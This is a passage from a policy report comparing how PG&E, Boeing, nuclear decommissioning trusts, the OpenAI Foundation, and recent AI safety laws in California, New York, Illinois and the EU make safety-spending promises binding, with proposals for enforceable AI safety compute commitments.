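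An earlier gap was larger. The CPUC said PG&E had spent $183 million less than authorised on replacing old pipelines between 1987 and 1999, and did not know what had happened to the unspent money, according to International Business Times' *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes*.

The $50 million comes to only about $4 million a year over twelve years, and it was meant for different pipes from the one that exploded. The audits therefore do not show that missing money caused the explosion. Even the shortfall on transmission pipes is disputed. The consultancy Brattle studied twelve years of spending by PG&E's transmission and storage business and concluded in *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that the company had spent at least as much as the CPUC authorised. Brattle also criticised the methods of an audit prepared for the regulator's staff.

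Specialists disagreed about whether PG&E had spent the money at all, probably in part because the CPUC's decisions did not always give a clear figure for each kind of work. PG&E's current reports still compare its spending with "imputed" amounts, which someone has to work out from the decision. Ava Community Energy wants the commission to publish approved spending in a consistent table.

### The $1.6 billion penalty

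In April 2015 the CPUC ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion. This included $850 million for improving the gas transmission system, $400 million in rebates to gas customers, $300 million for the state treasury and $50 million for the commission's own safety activities (Los Angeles Times, *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast*, 2015).

An ordinary fine would have gone entirely to the state. In a filing to the CPUC (2013), a supporter of a $2.25 billion penalty argued that a fine paid to the state would not make the pipes safer, and that shareholders should pay for safety work instead. The same filing put the investment needed at about twice the $2.25 billion, but cited Overland's suggestion that a larger penalty could endanger safety. A company may struggle to raise money for repairs if the regulator has just taken too much from it.

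PG&E normally earns a profit on the pipes it installs, because the CPUC adds their cost to the *rate base*, the investment on which customers pay a return. Most of the $850 million went to investments that PG&E could not add to the rate base, according to Electricity Forum's *CPUC penalizes PG&E $1.6 billion for pipeline violations*. Otherwise, PG&E could have profited from the penalty. A PG&E filing shows that the commission finalised how the $850 million would affect rates only in December 2016, and that PG&E then had to ask the tax authorities whether the method met their rules.

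If the filing's estimate was right, the $850 million would have covered less than a fifth of the about $4.5 billion of work the system needed. PG&E would probably have had to do much of this work anyway and charge its customers for it, so the order may have changed who paid more than how much work PG&E did. San Bruno's mayor, Jim Ruane, praised the size of the penalty but complained that the commission had ignored the city's request for an independent panel.

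### Returning what was not spent

California also changed what happens to unspent money. *CA Pub Util Code Section 969* requires a gas company to keep a *balancing account* for certain costs of maintaining transmission pipelines and checking their condition, recording what customers pay for this work and what the company spends on it. At the end of each rate-case cycle, the company must return any unspent money to customers with interest.

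A *one-way* balancing account can only return money to customers. A *two-way* account also lets the company collect more if it overspends, usually after the regulator has reviewed the costs. The table assumes that the CPUC authorised 100, and leaves out interest.

| | PG&E spends 80 | PG&E spends 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing account | Keeps 20 | Bears the extra 20 |
| One-way account | Returns 20 to customers | Bears the extra 20 |
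| Two-way account | Returns 20 to customers | Can collect up to 20 more |

A draft bill from the California Legislature (2011) would have required a one-way account for this pipeline work, but Section 969 lets the commission choose a two-way one. PG&E currently has both kinds. According to its published rate terms, its account for wildfire work on the gas system is one-way, while PG&E's *Gas Preliminary Statement Part EJ* (2026) sets up a two-way account for gas storage.

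A one-way account removes the profit from skipping safety work but does not make the company do the work. If PG&E spends only 80 of a budgeted 100, it returns the other 20 to customers and breaks even, just as it would if it spent the full 100. A manager can therefore still assign the engineers elsewhere and leave some of the pipe work undone. Because the company settles the account only at the end of the cycle, it can also postpone work for several years before it has to return any money.

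Two-way accounts can become expensive because they remove the company's fear of overspending. Borden (2023), testifying for the consumer group TURN, reported that PG&E had spent $683 million on routine tree-trimming and similar work for which the CPUC had authorised $252 million, an overspend of 171%. He argued that the company's heavy use of such accounts called for a different approach to rein in uncontrolled spending.

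### Yearly reports and their effect

PG&E has submitted spending reports since 2011, according to the CPUC's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*. California passed a law in 2017 to strengthen this reporting across its utilities because they had at times not been spending money as authorised, according to a legislative analysis quoted by Cal Advocates, the state's official advocate for utility customers. PG&E's report for 2024 compares approved costs with actual spending and gives units of work, according to the CPUC (2025).

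Reporting units of work as well as dollars is an improvement. Suppose PG&E collects $100 to replace ten miles of pipe. If it replaces all ten for $80, a one-way account requires it to return the $20 it saved through efficiency. If it wastes money and replaces only eight miles for $100, it returns nothing. A report that includes miles would show the two-mile shortfall. But it would count ten miles of fairly safe pipe the same as ten miles about to fail, so the company could look good by choosing the easiest work.

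There is little evidence that the accounts and reports have changed PG&E's behaviour. The overspending on trees is the opposite of what Overland found on gas pipes, but wildfires gave the company a strong reason to cut back trees, and it expected to recover at least some of the cost from customers. In 2018, a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The fire involved the electricity business, so it does not prove that the gas reforms failed, but it does show that PG&E was still not a safe company after seven years of spending reports.

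The checks are also weaker than they sound. The CPUC's staff analysed the differences between approved and actual spending in PG&E's 2020 report, but concluded overall that the report followed the commission's guidance. A company can spend too little and still comply with that guidance if it reports its spending accurately. Ava Community Energy says the commission does not regularly audit whether utilities spend approved money as authorised, despite laws requiring it to. The commission has ordered occasional audits, such as the one by Crowe (2021) of PG&E's wildfire spending. According to the newsletter longform.social, Cal Advocates has only recently proposed rules for penalising utilities based on a newer set of accountability reports.

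### Boeing's $455 million

Boeing's spending obligation came from a criminal case. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about the aircraft's flight-control software. The same day, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Boeing paid penalties and compensation and built a programme to prevent and detect fraud.

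In May 2024 federal prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement. They accepted that Boeing had considerably improved its compliance programme, but found that it had not extended the programme far enough into its factories. Senior executives had prioritised moving aircraft through the factories over reducing out-of-sequence work, which makes defects more likely. The prosecutors were judging the quality of the programme, so Boeing could have spent heavily on it and still breached the agreement.

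Under the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing would plead guilty, serve three years of probation, and invest at least $455 million in its compliance, quality and safety programmes during that time. Prosecutors described this as about 75% more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on its corporate compliance programme in 2024.

The 75% increase makes Boeing's promise look firmer than it was. An investment of $455 million over three years is about $152 million a year. If that is 75% more than the planned compliance budget, the budget must have been about $87 million a year. Boeing would have spent roughly $260 million over three years at that rate anyway, which leaves $195 million of new money. But the $455 million also covers quality and safety, while the budget it is compared with covers compliance alone. An aircraft manufacturer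 presumably already spends large sums on quality and safety, so Boeing might have been able to reach $455 million largely by relabelling existing spending.

Under the agreement, the fees of the independent monitor Boeing had to hire did not count toward the required spending, but the cost of carrying out the monitor's recommendations did.

### From probation to prosecutors

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024 because of its terms for the monitor, but he did not object to the $455 million. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), he objected to a clause requiring prosecutors to choose the monitor in keeping with their commitment to diversity and inclusion. He also thought the agreement gave the court too small a role, since the monitor would answer to prosecutors and the court could not treat a refusal to follow the monitor's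 anti-fraud recommendations as a violation of probation.

Some of the victims' families had asked for the court to select the monitor and receive the monitor's reports. They argued that prosecutors had already supervised Boeing for three years and had failed to make it comply. The government answered that it had a proven record of overseeing companies and that its approach would save the probation office's resources. The families' argument was stronger, because by the government's own account Boeing had just breached the previous agreement.

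In May 2025 prosecutors and Boeing signed a different deal that did not require the company to plead guilty. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) again requires Boeing to spend at least $455 million, and Boeing gives the same figure in a securities filing.

| | Plea agreement, July 2024 | Non-prosecution agreement, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending counts from | The start of probation | July 24, 2024 |
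| Spending counts until | The end of three years' probation | Two years after signing, or after the consultant's hiring if later |
| Proof goes to | Prosecutors and the probation office, at least yearly | Prosecutors, at least every six months |
| Outside adviser | A monitor chosen by prosecutors | A compliance consultant who reports to prosecutors |
| Who decides whether Boeing has fallen short | The court, if prosecutors bring it a breach | Prosecutors alone |

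Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* had asked whether earlier spending would count towards the total, and it does. The spending period is almost three years, but ten months of it had passed when Boeing signed.

Within five business days of signing, Boeing also had to place $444.5 million for the families and a further $243.6 million penalty in escrow accounts, out of its reach until the court closed the case. The $455 million for its own programmes stays with Boeing, which only has to prove later that it spent the money. That sum is roughly 40% of the total of about $1.14 billion that Boeing agreed to pay.

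### The dismissal and the appeal

Prosecutors needed the judge's permission to drop the charge, and some families asked him to refuse. O'Connor agreed that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", as FlightGlobal quotes him, but dismissed the case in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he found that the government had not acted in bad faith and had given reasons for its request. One was that a jury might acquit Boeing, sparing it further punishment. The government also said that the families of more than 100 victims supported or did not oppose settling the case, according to American Machinist's *Boeing's 737 MAX Plea Deal Approved*.

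If Judge O'Connor had refused to dismiss the charge, it would have achieved little, because the agreement was already in force and would still have barred prosecutors from pursuing the case. The agreement gave the court no power over Boeing, although O'Connor had rejected the earlier plea agreement for giving it too little.

The families appealed, and in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from it, and that prosecutors had not misled them about the 2025 deal. It also held that the law on victims' rights did not allow it to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the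 court had told them in 2023 they were too early and now told them they were too late. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect in June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Prosecutors may still enforce the agreement well. They can declare a breach without a judge's approval, they receive proof of spending twice as often as the plea agreement required, and they showed in 2024 that they were willing to find Boeing in breach. The court of appeals confirmed that they can revive the charge if Boeing violates the agreement. But the Justice Department wanted a guilty plea in 2024 and settled for less in 2025. If it loses interest in enforcing the $455 million commitment, nobody else can enforce it.

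### The five questions

| | PG&E's one-way account | Boeing's non-prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What is the promise? | An approved sum for listed work in each rate-case cycle | At least $455 million for compliance, quality and safety |
| Who can change it? | The CPUC | Boeing and prosecutors, by written agreement |
| What does falling short cost? | The unspent money, plus interest | A possible prosecution, or up to a year's extension |
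| Who would notice? | The CPUC's staff and customers' advocates | Prosecutors |
| Who can compel performance? | The CPUC | Prosecutors |

PG&E's arrangement defines the work more precisely than Boeing's and lets more people check it, but the penalty for falling short is small. Boeing faces a much heavier penalty because a criminal conviction could threaten its government contracts. That threat probably matters more to Boeing than another fine. But prosecutors may hesitate to seek so severe a penalty over a shortfall of, say, $20 million, whereas the CPUC can routinely recover that amount from PG&E.

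### An order for an AI developer

A court or regulator could order an AI developer to spend a set amount on safety research and testing, but would have to resolve several issues that caused problems at PG&E and Boeing.

- The order should specify chip-hours on a named type of chip, and not only dollars. A developer that uses its own chips can choose what to charge its safety team for them. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, but at $4 it buys only 25 million.
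- The required amount should come on top of what the developer already spends on the same kinds of work, starting from the date of the order. An auditor would have to measure that existing spending first.
- The order needs a list of qualifying work that leaves out product moderation and the auditor's own fees. It should also name the models to test and the tests to run, so that the developer cannot meet it with expensive but useless work.
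- Checks should come every quarter and before each major release. PG&E can replace next year a pipe that it neglected this year, but nobody can save an unused chip-hour.
- The developer should lose any money it does not spend. Returning it to customers, as PG&E does, would not pay for any safety work, so the money could go to an outside evaluator or to a trustee.
- Someone besides the officials who negotiated the order should be able to enforce it. The order could require the developer to send its records to a court-appointed monitor, who could report a shortfall directly to the judge.

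The CPUC can impose terms on PG&E because it controls the company's prices. No regulator sets the price of access to an AI model, so a similar order would have to come from a law authorizing it or from the settlement of a case in which the developer had something to lose by refusing.

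## Trust funds for nuclear decommissioning and the OpenAI Foundation

PG&E and Boeing kept control of their safety money until they spent it. A company can instead hand the money to a trustee, who releases it only for a stated purpose. Most owners of American nuclear reactors do this with the money for dismantling their plants. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for causes that include AI safety, but it still holds the wealth itself, mostly as OpenAI shares.

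### Giving up the money early

A nuclear reactor earns money for decades, then costs hundreds of millions of dollars to dismantle after it stops earning. By then the owner would rather delay the work and may be bankrupt. If the owner pays into a trust while the plant is selling electricity, the money is set aside when it is easy to spare, and the owner cannot take it back later.

If the laboratory in the first section's example had handed its safety chips to a trustee in January, it could not have got them back by cutting its safety budget after the rival's release, so it would have had nothing to gain from the cut. Unlike a penalty, a trust works even if nobody has estimated in advance how tempting a cut will be, but the laboratory must still be willing to give up the chips in January.

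### How a decommissioning trust works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires "reasonable assurance" that an owner will have the money to decommission its plant. NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets a minimum for each reactor. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, it is

minimum = $105 million × (0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*)

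where *L*, *E* and *B* are the current costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste, as multiples of their 1986 levels. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial twelve times as much (invented figures), the multiplier is 4.98 and the minimum is about $523 million.

The owner does not choose these multiples, and they can go down. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Hikes Price Tag on Nuclear Plant Waste Burial Cleanup Funds*, the NRC's 2025 update probably lowered the average minimum, because two of the country's four disposal sites had become moderately cheaper. An owner may use its own estimate for the site if it is no lower than the formula amount.

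The owner can provide the money in several ways:

- **Prepayment.** The owner deposits the full amount before the reactor starts. NRC rules for newer designs require an account that is separate from the owner's assets and outside its administrative control.
- **A sinking fund.** The owner pays into an outside trust over the plant's life. This is mainly for owners who can recover the cost from electricity customers through regulated charges.
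- **A guarantee.** An insurer, a bank or the parent company promises to pay if the owner does not.

A trust is the most common way to set aside decommissioning money, according to Mondaq's *NRC staff issues findings from 2021 decommissioning status reports*. NRC staff used to review trust agreements one at a time, when a plant's licence changed hands. In 1999 the commission told them to write a general rule, which was meant to make it more certain that enough money would be available for decommissioning (NRC, 2002). Under the rule, the owner may not direct the trust's day-to-day investments. The trust also may not buy shares in the owner or any other reactor operator, except through index funds and similar products, so an accident that ruins the owner should not also empty the fund.

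The owner can withdraw the money in stages. It can use 3% of the formula minimum (about $16 million in the example above) for planning, and another 20% (about $105 million) once it has closed the plant, sent the NRC its decommissioning plan and waited 90 days. It must submit a detailed cost estimate for the site before using the rest. No withdrawal may leave the fund with too little to keep the reactor safe if the work stops unexpectedly.

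Owners report to the NRC at least every two years, by March 31. eCFR's *Reporting and recordkeeping requirements*, which covers the newer designs, requires the report to state how much the owner needs and how much it has accumulated. Owners of closed plants report every year. NRC's *Decommissioning Planning* (2011) tightened the rules for them by requiring additional financial assurance if the fund and its expected earnings will not cover the remaining work. Owners of operating plants also have to make up shortfalls, and after the stock market fell in 2008 the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would do it.

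The trusts now hold tens of billions of dollars in total. NRC staff reviewed the 2021 reports and found that every reactor, operating or closed, had adequate funds. This is a much better record than that of any voluntary AI commitment, but the NRC judges adequacy against its own minimum. Congress's auditors found in 2012 that, for several reactors, the formula for this minimum gave far less than the owner's detailed estimate. The rules also let owners count on future investment returns of up to 2% a year above inflation.

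### What Vermont Yankee's trust paid for

The NRC's definition of decommissioning leaves out spent fuel, the highly radioactive used fuel that plants store on site. The federal government promised to start collecting it in 1998 but has nowhere to put it, so owners of closed plants must pay for guards and storage indefinitely.

Entergy closed Vermont Yankee in December 2014 with about $665 million in its trust. Entergy estimated the full cost of decommissioning, fuel storage and site restoration at about $1.24 billion. In 2015 the NRC granted an exemption that let Entergy use the trust to manage spent fuel, and waived the notice normally required for such withdrawals. The NRC reasoned that enough would remain for decommissioning. Entergy planned to leave the reactor dormant for decades while the fund grew.

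Vermont objected because it feared the fund would run short. Growing at 2% a year above inflation, $665 million would take about 32 years to reach $1.24 billion if nobody withdrew anything. Withdrawing $100 million at the start would leave the fund about $188 million smaller by then. The state asked the NRC's commissioners for a hearing. In 2016 they refused, but told their staff to study the exemption's environmental effects.

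The exemption did not prevent the plant's demolition, and Entergy sold it in 2019 to NorthStar, a demolition company that planned to finish the job decades sooner than Entergy had. Storing spent fuel safely is also necessary, and it would have been odd to let a closed plant run out of money for guards while its trust held hundreds of millions of dollars. But owners can often recover storage costs from the federal government in court. Unless they pay the recovered money back into the trust, the exemption lets them spend the trust's money on a cost that the government eventually covers.

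Several other closed plants got similar exemptions. NRC's *Regulatory Improvements for Power Reactors Transitioning to Decommissioning* then recommended general rules on trust funds and spent fuel planning, so that the NRC would not have to decide each case separately. The exception has become fairly routine. The list of permitted uses grew to include a related one, but no owner took money for dividends or a new power station, which the trust would have prevented. A trust for AI safety research might similarly start paying for product moderation, if its supervisor agreed that moderation was close enough to safety research. Reactor owners at least had to ask a regulator, which published its reasons.

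### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit that controls it took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26%. The Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience". WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the promise had no time frame. The Foundation also did not divide the money between the two causes.

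In March 2026 the chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, including early funding towards the $25 billion. AI resilience covers the effects of AI on children, protection against biological threats, and model safety. Only model safety, which includes independent testing and basic research, is close to what this report calls safety research and evaluation.

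| | Total grants | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million | $1.95 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Probably under $1 million |
| 2026, to early December | About $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | No total found |

The 2024 safety figure combines two grants listed in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026): $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. Almost all of the 2025 money went to other causes. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, which leaves about half a million dollars of the year's total.

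The 2026 figures come from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief Chinese report that relies on other coverage. If they are right, the Foundation approved its $1 billion ahead of schedule. In June, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, wrote in *AI 時代的韌性* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety among the programme's four initial areas. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the $1 billion. The actual split could be quite different, and the Foundation may have approved more since June.

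Even $33 million would be many times what the OpenAI Foundation gave to AI safety in 2024. But at $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to deliver $25 billion, and longer if the grants for jobs and community groups do not count toward that total.

### Wealth held in OpenAI shares

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion. The year-end total consisted of $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of its shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the tax filing. Virtually none of it was cash, so to pay large grants the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or get money from the company.

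A nuclear trust could not hold a portfolio like this. If OpenAI's value halved, the $25 billion would go from 15% of the Foundation's assets to 30%, and the board would have a good excuse to give more slowly. The Foundation's assets would also lose value if research it funded led governments to restrict OpenAI's products. But if the risks from AI grow with OpenAI's success, the money available to deal with them grows too, which would not happen with a fund invested in government bonds.

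American tax law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so this rule does not apply to it. If it did, the foundation would have to spend more than $8 billion a year from its $167 billion in assets. The $1 billion it plans to spend is about 0.6% of those assets. It may be sensible to start slowly, since few organisations could spend $8 billion a year on AI safety well, but a minimum that rises over time would still be harder to forget than a promise with no date.

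The people who decide on the grants also oversee the company. At the restructuring, the Foundation's board included Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. All its members also sat on OpenAI's corporate board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and this committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A published figure for safety grants would help outsiders do that.

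### What the attorneys general can enforce

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, because it is based in one and incorporated in the other. In October 2025 it accepted conditions from both:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not investors' returns.
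- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, up to stopping the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke these terms, or if the Foundation spent charitable money on something outside its mission. As far as is publicly known, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has accepted this much outside control over its governance. But the conditions cover who decides and what they may consider, and neither agreement appears to set a timetable for the $25 billion or a minimum for AI safety. If the board gave $24 billion to medical research and $1 billion to AI resilience over thirty years, an attorney general would have trouble proving a violation.

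### Who can sue over a charitable promise

A charity must use a *restricted gift* for the purpose the donor stated. It can normally lift the restriction only with the donor's agreement or a court's approval. If the donor states no purpose, the charity's board decides how to use the gift within its general mission.

Traditionally, only the attorney general could sue a charity for ignoring a restriction on a gift. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court ruled that a foundation that had paid for nursing scholarships could not sue the university that received the money and later closed its nursing school, because the foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift. In 2001, however, a New York court let a donor's widow sue a hospital over $10 million he had promised for treating alcoholism. Donors who want to be sure they can sue should therefore write that right into the gift agreement.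 They can also name a second charity that receives the money if the first misuses it, which gives the second a reason to monitor the first.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to enforce a looser kind of promise. He had given it $38 million in its early years and claimed that it had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers denied that the donations came with any such commitment. Musk wanted the company to pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit and to undo its restructuring.

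In May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict. The jury did not decide what OpenAI had promised. California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk testified that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports, though the judge suggested that such a finding of fact would be hard to overturn.

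The time limit matters for promises that take years to carry out, because a donor who notices in the first year that a charity is spending money on the wrong thing, and accepts assurances that it will catch up, may have no claim left by the fifth year.

Even a donor who acted promptly could not enforce the $25 billion promise. The Foundation made that promise about its own assets, so no donor attached a condition to them, and the researchers who might receive grants have no contract.

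| | Nuclear decommissioning trust | OpenAI Foundation's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| What is the promise? | At least the formula minimum, for one reactor | $25 billion for two causes, with no dates or division |
| Who can change it? | The NRC, by exemption or a new rule | The Foundation's board |
| What does a change cost? | More money or guarantees from the owner | Bad publicity |
| Who would notice? | The NRC, from regular reports | Readers of tax filings, almost a year later |
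| Who can compel performance? | The NRC, with a trustee holding the money | Attorneys general, but probably not over slow giving |

The OpenAI Foundation could make its pledge binding by giving, say, $2 billion to an independent charity for AI testing, under an agreement that a second charity could enforce. The Foundation would have to sell shares first, and would then lose control of the money.

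### Whether a trustee can hold compute

A trustee can hold dollars for ten years but can't store chip-hours that way. A developer that wants to set aside compute for safety so that it can't take it back has roughly three choices, and each loses value differently. The table assumes that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, an invented rate that leaves the price at 34% of its original level after three years (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

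| Bought today | After three years |
|---|---|
| $100 of cloud credit | Buys 2.9 times as much computing as today, if the provider cuts its prices |
| A chip that costs $100 | Works at the same speed, but an equally fast new one costs $34 |
| Capacity reserved at $100 a year | Still costs $100 a year, when the market price is $34 |

**Prepaid credits** seem to hold their value best, as long as they are in dollars. A credit for hours on a named chip would lose value as the chip became outdated. Even dollar credits cover a shrinking share of a fast-growing developer's computing. If its fleet triples every year, it is 27 times as large after three years, so credits that by then buy 2.9 times as much computing cover about a ninth of the share they covered at first. Credits can also expire, and the provider sets the prices. If the provider goes bankrupt, the holder may have to seek repayment alongside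 its other creditors.

A separate body that owns its own chips has more protection, because no executive can refuse its requests for computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team would have benefited from this. But the body has to pay for electricity, a building and repairs, and after a few years its chips may lack the memory to run the newest models. It would also need a fund to replace them, or it would lose its independence once they were outdated.

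**Reserved capacity** is a contract to use a set number of chips for a set period. Unlike an internal safety team, a trustee who signs it can sue if the company breaks it. Courts usually award money rather than order a company to deliver what it promised, so the contract should set compensation high enough to rent the same capacity elsewhere. It could also let the trustee switch to newer chips each year at the market price. Otherwise, the trustee bears the whole loss in the table's last row. But if chips become scarce and prices rise, the reservation is the most valuable of the three.

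For research that is years away, a trustee should probably hold mostly money and buy computing when researchers need it, with some capacity reserved in case of shortages. Reactor owners similarly set money aside decades before they hire a demolition crew. But the NRC's trustees can hire any competent contractor, whereas much safety research requires the developer's unreleased models. Without access to those models, a trustee could study only older or openly available ones, however much computing it had. The developer would therefore have to sign a second contract giving the trustee's researchers secure access to each new model for as long as the money lasts.

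## Laws that hold AI developers to their own published frameworks

A trustee can protect safety money only after a developer agrees to hand it over, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have imposed duties that large developers cannot decline. The three American states require each company to follow whatever safety framework it publishes. None of these laws sets a minimum for safety compute, but they might make a figure binding if a company promises one.

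Suppose a developer's framework promises 20% of its compute to safety research, and the developer then lowers the share to 5%. The law treats an announced cut quite differently from a silent one.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The act, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

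The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it makes sure its staff carry out the framework. The list does not include compute, money or staff numbers. A developer may add a promise to devote a share of these to safety, and it then has to keep that promise.

A developer can also change the share. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need approval or have to give advance notice, and the act sets no standard for the justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act also does not define "material modification". A cut from 20% to 5% surely qualifies, but a developer could argue that a cut to 18%, or a slightly wider definition of safety research, does not.

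The announced cut is therefore legal. The developer replaces 20% with 5%, gives fiercer competition as its reason, and from then on has to deliver only 5%.

The silent cut is illegal because the developer no longer complies with its own framework. If it tells the public that it is complying, it also violates a ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, so it could cover a promise in a blog post. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In 2024, OpenAI told five senators that it was keeping its compute pledge. If it repeated that statement today, California would first have to establish what the pledge meant.

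Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and somebody has to tell the attorney general about the cut. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these need not cover spending, so an employee is a likelier source. The act bans retaliation against certain employees who report violations to the attorney general, and bans contracts that prevent such reports. This would help people like the OpenAI staff who feared for their jobs and shares. However, it protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A researcher working on the theory of controlling future systems might not qualify.

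An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### New York and Illinois

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule as California's law, so developers there will also be able to cut a promised budget legally if they announce the cut. Each repeat violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million, and private citizens cannot sue under the act.

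New York's act requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and has developers pay its running costs. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, and could perhaps use this power to make developers publish their safety share every year. Developers could still cut the share, but to hide a cut they would have to file a false report.

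Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Both the audits and the duty to follow a framework start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms for the yearly audit:

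- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements and describes any material deviations.
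- The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the "empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. Latham & Watkins interprets this as including whether those staff have enough resources. None of the three state laws comes much closer than that to requiring a check of a developer's safety budget.

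In the example, the auditor would be the first outsider with both access to the records and a duty to look for the silent cut. But a developer that cut its safety share just after one audit could hide the cut for most of a year, and the word "substantially" gives it some room to fall short. Good auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects many financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and many safety researchers to lack auditing experience or the required independence.

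### Europe's duty to provide resources

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties apply whatever a developer has promised, so it cannot escape them by editing its framework.

A Code of Practice explains how to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models. Developers can sign it or show in some other way that they comply with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", so a signatory would find it hard to justify testing only before release.

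The Code also requires a developer to give the people who manage its risks the staff, money, information and computing they need, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Code is the only one of these regimes that mentions compute for safety work, but it doesn't set an amount. It also covers risk management rather than research in general, so a developer could cut research on explaining how models work from 20% of its compute to 5% and still give its testers everything they asked for.

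Under the European rules, the main issue in the example is therefore whether the remaining compute is enough to manage the risks. An announced cut that is legal in California could be illegal in Europe if it left testers with too little compute. A silent cut could cause a signatory further trouble, because the Code also calls for developers to carry out their own frameworks.

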